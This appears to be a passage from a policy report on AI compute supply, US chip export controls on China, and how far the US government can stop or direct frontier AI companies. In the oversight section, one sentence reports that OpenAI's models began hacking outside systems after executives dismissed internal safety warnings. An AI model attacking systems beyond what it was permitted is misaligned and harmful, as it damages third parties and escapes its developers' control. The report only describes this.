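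Anthropic seems particularly exposed to SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half its total compute and infrastructure bill. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from its largest customer. If this was the same money, SpaceX provided a large part of Anthropic's compute, but less than half, because short-term capacity costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

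Some of the replacement capacity is also uncertain. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on all its arrangements, but $213.8 billion of that is for deals that depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to borrow, or include a right to withdraw. It expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027, months after SpaceX could leave. But Anthropic expects about $46 billion of longer-term compute in the year to September 2027, so losing SpaceX would probably slow it down without crippling it.

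The dependence could grow. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports Musk saying that Anthropic could seek another 10 GW from SpaceX, more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Musk also expects SpaceX to have at least 13 GW of new capacity running by the end of 2027. Neither figure is a contractual commitment, and Musk benefits from making demand look strong.

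A company that rents chips can protect itself by spreading its work across suppliers. Anthropic has built software that moves jobs between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it does not depend entirely on one design or one cloud. This would help if a single supplier withdrew and others had spare chips, but during a general shortage Anthropic might have nowhere to move its work.

### Google's advantage as an owner

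Google can shift the chips it owns to AI research without another company's permission. Epoch AI finds that Google is the largest owner because of its TPUs, which make up about 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Google still needs TSMC to manufacture the TPUs, and it rents some capacity from SpaceX.

Just over half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use its Gemini models. Google DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, used about 1.6 million of the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Google had running at the end of 2025. That was slightly less than OpenAI used. If Google had given DeepMind all of this compute, the laboratory would have had 2.3 times as much as OpenAI.

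In the two-firm illustration, a twofold advantage in chips was enough to create a widening lead. Gaining that advantage would be very expensive for Google, which would have to abandon its cloud customers and switch off the systems that choose its advertisements. Moving its own internal chips to research first would be much less expensive and bring part of the benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic can also move chips from customers to research, but they have no large reserve of chips that someone else is using.

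OpenAI cannot redirect some of the chips that run its models. Microsoft offers those models to its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft uses for this may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own supply. In a race, Microsoft would decide how to use those chips. Anthropic's models also run on cloud companies' own services, but Anthropic pays for that compute, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly 10% of its total.

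Anthropic has begun to look for compute providers that do not compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide and manage dedicated data centres and Anthropic leases the compute, so it is still a renter. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

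Many parties can have a stake in the same group of chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than 1 GW of TPUs. Google designed the chips. A company set up for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies own the buildings and rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud firm, which in turn rents them to Anthropic.

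If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the chip lease or arrange a sale. If Fluidstack stops paying at one of the sites, Google can take over its lease. As long as Anthropic has money, a five-year lease from a company that develops no AI is probably safer for it than a deal that a rival can end with 90 days' notice. But if Anthropic ran short of money, even briefly, a competitor could end up with its chips.

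### Chips in another country

Ownership figures do not show where chips are. Epoch AI notes that American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, while most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. Some of the most important sites are in the United States. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, apparently all or mostly for Anthropic. This was about 40% of Anthropic's compute.

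The Gulf could become another major location. The 5 GW campus planned in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would run about 4.6 million H100-equivalents if it used the same mix of chips as OpenAI did in 2025. Google held only slightly more in total at the time. But if operating compute tripled each year from 16 million H100-equivalents, this would be only about 3% of the total by the end of 2027, so a campus of this size matters more to the company that relies on it than to the balance between countries.

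A host government can act much faster than a chip supplier. It can stop a data centre within hours by cutting off electricity or sending in police, without needing to understand the chips. It could use the threat alone to obtain a share of the compute or access to the owner's best models.

Seized chips are harder to use because the new operator would need skilled staff, spare parts and software, and the chips' designers could refuse to help. The owner might also delete its models before losing control of the site. But the host country could run an open-weight model instead and be only months behind the public frontier. Standard Nvidia chips would be the most useful to it, because many engineers outside Nvidia know how to work with them.

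Whether the host only switches the chips off or gives them to someone else makes a big difference. Suppose a leader has twice as many chips as its rival and keeps a quarter of its chips in a third country. If the host switches those chips off, the leader still has one and a half times as many as the rival, but if the host gives them to the rival, both have the same number.

A host would have to weigh this against what it stood to lose. Foreign companies would stop building there, the United States could refuse licences for further chips, and a country that relied on American military protection might lose that too. These penalties would deter most governments in normal times. They would deter less in a short software explosion, because a host that expected the race to end within months would care less about future chip deliveries.

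Attackers can stop a site's chips from running by damaging its power supply or cooling, so they can affect the race without capturing the site or destroying the chips. The UAE is splitting up its planned campus for this reason. If the country divided 5 GW equally among ten sites, a successful strike on one would disable a tenth of the compute. But the country would have ten sites to defend, and developers would find it harder to train one large model across all of them. SpaceX's trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres suggests that linking sites can be a serious problem even without a war.

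Developers could respond by keeping their largest training runs at home and serving customers from foreign sites, since serving customers is easier to split across locations. Today, this would reduce the damage from an attack or a seizure. But once AI does most of the research, the same kind of chips would run the automated researchers, and a developer that lost its foreign sites would have to choose between using its remaining chips for customers or for research.

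## What US chip export controls show about supply as leverage

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. These controls are the closest existing test of whether controlling chip supply gives one country power over another's AI progress. After four years, the results are mixed. Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but the best Chinese models trail American ones by months.

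The controls have clearly made chips scarcer in China, but they have won few concessions from the Chinese government, which has found supplies of its own to withhold.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

TSMC makes most of the best AI chips in Taiwan, so ordinary export controls on goods leaving the United States would have little effect. The United States therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods that foreign companies make abroad.

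Suppose a company in Beijing designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. No American company takes part in the sale, and the chip has no American parts. But TSMC's factories use American machines, and the designer probably used American software. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip falls under American law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. If the chip is also powerful enough, TSMC needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. TSMC complies because the United States could fine it or cut it off from American machines and software.

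Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, was an early target. After the United States extended the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020, TSMC stopped making chips for the company. Huawei then had no comparable phone chip for about three years, until August 2023, when it released a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC used a 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the one TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020.

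### Thresholds and workarounds

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip rule | Restricts chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast links to other chips, along with tools for advanced factories |
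| October 2023 | Revised rule | Drops the condition about links and covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| December 2024 | Memory rule | Restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Creates a worldwide licensing system, which the government never enforces |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Allows case-by-case approval of some chips for China |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Restricts large-scale renting to Chinese companies and exports to five more countries |

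Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just inside the limits. After the 2022 rule, it sold China the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but has slower links between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia offered the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but moves data to and from memory faster, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

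The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last days. The rule would have divided the world into tiers and restricted exports of some model weights as well as chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the November rule, reports that BIS has formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the category for model weights. American export controls therefore apply mainly to chips and machines, which officials can at least try to count, and much less to trained models.

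The January 2026 rule loosened the controls. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny licenses to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. An American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, and the exporter has to list remote users in China and several other countries.

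Two further conditions limit the quantity. China can receive at most half as many units of each product as American customers have received, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. If American customers had received a million H200s, the first condition would allow exports of 500,000, which would provide almost half as much compute as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But because TSMC is short of wafers, an exporter might find it very hard to certify that the sale will divert no factory capacity.

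The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese company could therefore hope to install H200s in Shanghai but not in Malaysia. This seems backwards if the purpose is to keep leverage, because Washington can pressure a Malaysian data centre later but has no hold over chips already in Shanghai.

### Renting chips that China could not buy

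For most of this period, a Chinese company could legally rent restricted chips from a foreign owner, as long as the chips stayed outside China. The rules covered the sale and movement of chips but mostly not their use over the internet. In a statement, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers used American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

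The November 2026 rule aims to close this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already rent out this much have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

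Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Colossus 1 has roughly 400 times as much. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 chips at each of 100 unconnected sites. That arrangement would be poor for training one large model but reasonable for serving customers. It might also suit automated research, if thousands of AI systems could work separately and share only their results. The threshold might therefore restrict today's training runs better than it would restrict an intelligence explosion.

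*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. A Chinese internet company could claim that it used chips to recommend videos when it had used them to train a language model, and an inspector would need detailed records to tell the difference.

The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it treats as riskier than most countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

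Stopping Chinese developers from renting chips abroad deprives China of compute now, but it means Washington can no longer threaten to cut off that access later. Developers that depended on chips in Singapore could have lost access to them within weeks of a crisis. If the ban makes them rely on domestic chips instead, the United States will have less leverage over them in the future.

### What officials have established about Megaspeed

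The best-known suspected leak involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Stanciuc (2026) traces the payments in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, using corporate and customs records obtained by Bloomberg. Apex, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

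A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit for rented computing power. Firms like Megaspeed often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips, so the payment is consistent with ordinary renting and does not show that any chip went to China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation, which is still open. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no report of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

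On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology and should expect a refusal. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or could become involved in diverting chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, this is not a finding that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing.

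Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports the controls, treats Megaspeed as a Chinese shell company in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), which is further than the government has gone. He cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean firm in November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned chip sales to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. This is suspicious, but a young company with a large customer waiting might look much the same.

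McGuire also writes that other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped selling to it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Selling chips to Aivres requires no licence, because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, after news that he had concealed a relationship with Alice Huang made the case a political scandal. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but said that Nvidia had complied with the law. In 2025, he had said publicly that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about sales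 to China, but no court or agency has found that he did.

Huang's testimony makes it hard to deny that some smuggling occurs but reveals little about the amount. McGuire writes that the hearings' most important task was to find out how many chips had gone to China, and that Huang would not or could not give a number. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips. That many chips would be a tiny share of the world's stock but about a tenth of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

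### Three bills to tighten the controls

Congress is close to making the controls harder for a president to relax. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China fewer chipmaking machines. A third measure would require companies to track their chips.

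None of these bills was law in early December. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that the first had entered the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach all three, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

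Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text came out on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week. McGuire had expected the MATCH Act to ban all exports to China of ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced lithography tools China can still buy. He told Reuters that the final version was softer but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools. The ban would use the same kind of legal reach as the foreign direct product rule. ASML could not easily avoid it because it makes some of its light sources in California.

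If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling each year, it will grow about fivefold during an 18-month ban. China would have to increase its stock fivefold, without Blackwell chips, just to keep its present share.

### What Chinese factories can make

Chinese companies are quickly replacing Nvidia in their home market. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, expects Huawei to hold about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that he relies on Huawei's own data. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, attributes the shift partly to Beijing's push for self-reliance, so US export controls are not the only cause.

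Market share is a poor measure of capacity when the controls have shrunk the market. Suppose Nvidia sells 90 chips in China and Chinese companies sell 10. If a ban stops Nvidia's sales and Chinese output doubles, Chinese companies' market share rises from 10% to 100%, but the country gets 20 chips instead of 100.

Growth percentages can mislead in the same way when a company starts from almost nothing. Hart reports that revenue at Biren, a Chinese chip designer, rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Under its original contract with SpaceX, Anthropic was due to pay that much every four or five days.

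Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Hart puts the Ascend 910C at 60% to 70% of an H100's performance in running language models, and at about a seventh of a B300's in 4-bit arithmetic. The second comparison favors Nvidia because the B300 was designed for 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a 384-chip Huawei system could do about 1.7 times as much computation as Nvidia's 72-chip system, but used around four times the electricity. China has the power stations to run such systems, but it has to make more than five times as many chips for each one.

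Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By Hart's performance figures, these would equal up to 140,000 H100s, less than half of Colossus 1. Some private estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher than Kessler's. American officials have an interest in showing that the controls work, and part of the gap may come from processors that Huawei had already stockpiled. TSMC made some of these in Taiwan on an order from another Chinese company, without knowing that they were for Huawei.

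SMIC's main handicap is lithography. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, so SMIC prints its most advanced chips with older immersion machines that use a longer wavelength of light. It has to print the finest layers in several passes, each of which takes machine time and can introduce errors, so it gets fewer working chips from the same factory than it would with EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing one.

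High-bandwidth memory (HBM) could be an even tighter limit in the near term. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that Chinese memory makers had their best year yet but that none could produce HBM in volume. Huawei says it has its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer. China also stockpiled HBM before the American rules took effect. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the 7 million stacks Samsung shipped in December 2024 would be enough for about 875,000 chips if Huawei got them all. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will need a domestic supplier, smuggled memory or an easing of the rules to keep up its output.

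### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to less training compute. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to new research.

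These remarks are useful evidence because a company gains little from telling customers that its product is worse than a competitor's. They also suggest that the shortage hurts experiments most. A Chinese developer can usually find enough chips for one large training run, but it has few left for experiments after serving its customers. If automated research needs many experiments, a shortage of chips for them would slow it more than any other chip shortage.

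### Retaliation with minerals

China has responded by restricting materials that other countries need. The day after the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Companies use these in products such as radio chips, fibre-optic cables and batteries.

China's controls on rare earths have been far more effective. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these elements and the magnets that contain them. Shortages soon interrupted production at some car factories. In late May, the United States used a chokepoint of its own by telling makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew this requirement in early July as part of a deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

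In October 2025, China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The announcement followed an American rule that extended blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The two governments suspended both measures after their presidents met that month.

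Each country has thus forced the other to back down on a particular measure. The United States kept its main chip controls throughout, despite China's retaliation, but that retaliation has made every new restriction riskier for the United States. Beijing objected again in July 2026, when the three chip bills were added to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes this as a new escalation in the two countries' technological rivalry.

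In an intelligence explosion, cutting off a country's supply of magnets would affect different activities from cutting off its supply of chips. A magnet shortage would slow the production of robots, vehicles and machinery but would not affect data centres already running. It would therefore do little against a software explosion, but it could severely hinder a country trying to build robots and factories as fast as possible.

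### How a small share of compute fits a short lag

Supporters of the controls say they keep China's share of the world's compute small. Critics answer that Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier anyway, and that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 for this reason. His company had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but he was right that Chinese companies would replace Nvidia quickly.

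The two facts are compatible because AI has been improving so fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is 12 months behind. Training on the leader's outputs can shorten this lag. Epoch AI guessed that doing so could cut the compute needed to match a rival's model several-fold. The table shows the lag for different combinations.

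| Follower's compute | Without copying | If copying cuts the compute needed threefold | If copying cuts it fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the leader's | 8 months | 3 months | None |
| A tenth | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| A twentieth | 16 months | 10 months | 7 months |

Most measured lags between open-weight models and the frontier fall between about three and ten months. A Chinese developer with a tenth of an American leader's compute could trail by about that much without any secret source of chips. Rented and smuggled chips may also explain part of why the lag is short. The short lag therefore does not show that compute hardly matters.

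The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had typically provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Without controls, Chinese companies might have ended 2025 with 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute instead of 5%. Having two to four times as much compute would have put their developers about four to seven months further ahead. This is probably an upper estimate, because American companies' spending on chips has grown much faster than Chinese companies', and Beijing has itself discouraged purchases from Nvidia.

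The critics' argument about substitutes is harder to assess. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022, and some of Huawei's recent progress would have happened without the controls. But guaranteed customers give Huawei money and practical experience it would have struggled to get while competing with Nvidia. Huawei next wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If it succeeds, Chinese developers will have less reason to go back to Nvidia even if Washington lets them.

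For now, supporters have the better evidence on chips, since neither SMIC's output nor Chinese memory production has come close to replacing what China cannot buy. The critics may still prove right in the long run. A control that delays a rival by several months but makes it self-sufficient ten years later would be a mistake unless the decisive period of AI progress comes soon.

### Slow enforcement and a faster race

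A few months' lag would matter much more if AI did most of the research. In the two-firm illustration, a firm with a quarter of the leader's chips improves its software at a quarter of the pace. Copying would help the smaller firm less than copying helps today, because the leader could keep its best models private. The controls' effect on how many chips a firm starts with could then matter far more than their effect on models so far.

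New restrictions would probably come too late. In the illustration, with returns to research of 1.2, the leader improves its software 1,000-fold in 19 months. The United States took 12 months to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the H800, and just over four years to restrict chip rentals. It blacklisted Megaspeed 29 months after the company reportedly began importing chips.

Governments can move faster when they want to. BIS filed the remote-access rule within a week of the New York Times report about Megaspeed, though officials had probably started working on it earlier. A government that believed an intelligence explosion had begun might cut off all sales and rentals within days. Even then, Chinese companies would keep the chips they already had in China.

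The United States has never tried to deny China all useful chips. It allowed sales of the H800 and the H20, then opened the way for the H200, and for most of this period it did not restrict chip rental. So nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have fallen behind under a complete ban, or how China would have retaliated.

If an intelligence explosion lasted for years, controls on chipmaking machines would matter more than controls on finished chips. China has gone without EUV machines since ASML began selling them to other countries, and it still cannot make its own. AI could shorten the work of designing them but not the years of building and testing, so restricting machines before the explosion could still hold China back several years into it. The restriction also gives China its strongest reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can interrupt.

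## Whether companies or governments have the last word

Export controls let the American government decide which countries get chips. In the United States, companies own nearly all the chips and write nearly all the algorithms, so an American lead could leave control with the president, Congress or a few chief executives. Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest the government can stop a company much more easily than direct one.

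### The government's powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work. In 2020, the Trump administration used it to order General Motors to build ventilators. The government could also use it to get priority access to a cloud company's chips or a developer's models. No court has decided whether the government could use it to make a developer retrain a model to do things the developer has ruled out.

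A government can also buy influence by taking a stake in a company, and the terms of the stake can matter more than its size. In August 2025, the United States took a stake of just under 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already promised. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By contrast, the single "golden share" it had obtained in U.S. Steel two months earlier lets the president veto some major decisions, including certain plant closures.

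Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reports that the government has also taken a stake in IBM and that Trump planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies, though no legal mechanism existed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested that leading developers give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds. A stake of that size would give officials no say over chips or training runs unless it came with special rights.

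The government could also seize data centres by force, and a court might not stop it in time. President Truman seized most US steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later. In the two-firm illustration with returns of 1.2, the leader's tenth doubling of software efficiency takes one month. A government that held a developer's chips for eight weeks at that stage could change which firm was ahead before a court ruled against it.

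### What companies have that governments lack

A government that seized a developer would still need its researchers, who could resign. The threat of resignation would protect the developer less as AI took over the researchers' work, because officials could then use the models instead.

Officials also know little about unreleased models unless developers tell them. The consultancy EY reports that several developers agreed in May 2026 to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release. An executive order in June set up a process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Fortune (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. Both arrangements cover models that developers intend to release, while a software explosion would run on internal models that the public might never see.

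Serious warnings can stay inside a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The most direct test of the government's power as a buyer began with Anthropic's terms of use, which ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks and that it has supported the military since June 2024. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

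The table's dates up to March come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth tells Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude creates a significant supply chain risk |
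| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

TechInformed reports that, according to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Anthropic from government systems, to label it a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its two exceptions. He said the last two threats were contradictory, since the label implied Claude was a danger and using the Act implied it was essential. The department carried out the first two threats but not the third.

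Hegseth's most dangerous threat to Anthropic was a social media post on 27 February. *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) quotes him as writing that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and they supply most of Anthropic's compute. Taken literally, the post would have cut Anthropic off from most of its chips without new legislation or the use of force.

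The formal designation was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the department's letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. Anthropic had already argued that Hegseth had no legal authority to go further.

The two courts considered different legal powers and reached different conclusions about the department's motives. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin in California found "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but bars it from ordering federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

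The Washington court upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found that the department acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

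The department has excluded Claude but has not made Anthropic change its terms. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could do without that money, but not without Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The California ruling therefore protects Anthropic's position as a frontier developer far more than winning back the contract would.

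The dispute also shows how competition between developers helps the government. OpenAI almost immediately announced an agreement to supply AI for the department's classified networks. Even with this alternative, the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. A developer far ahead of its rivals would be much harder to replace, because the military would have to accept noticeably worse AI.

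Anthropic had some influence over military users even while the contract was in force. The court noted that restrictions the company builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A developer can therefore limit what officials do with a model through training as well as by contract, and officials may discover some limits only when they run into them.

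### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

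The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that many former officials and cybersecurity experts questioned the order's validity, but Anthropic complied the same day. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So an order can be effective for 18 days even when its legality is doubtful, and that is more than half the time the leader in the two-firm illustration needs for its tenth doubling.

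This is the best evidence that the government can act as fast as a company. But the order gave officials no control over what the models did, and OpenAI and Google could carry on as before. Such an order would also have less effect on a company whose AI did the research, since removing foreign employees would barely slow the work. The government would then have to order the company to stop running the models internally, and would need a way to check that the company had complied.

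### Oversight by agreement and by law

The Trump administration has mostly left routine oversight to the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu says it makes self-regulation the government's official response to a run of safety failures.

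The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can force companies to provide information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed the two companies, as part of an investigation that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Such an investigation could establish what a company knew about its models and lead to penalties. But developers release new models every few months, so much of the evidence will concern models they have already replaced.

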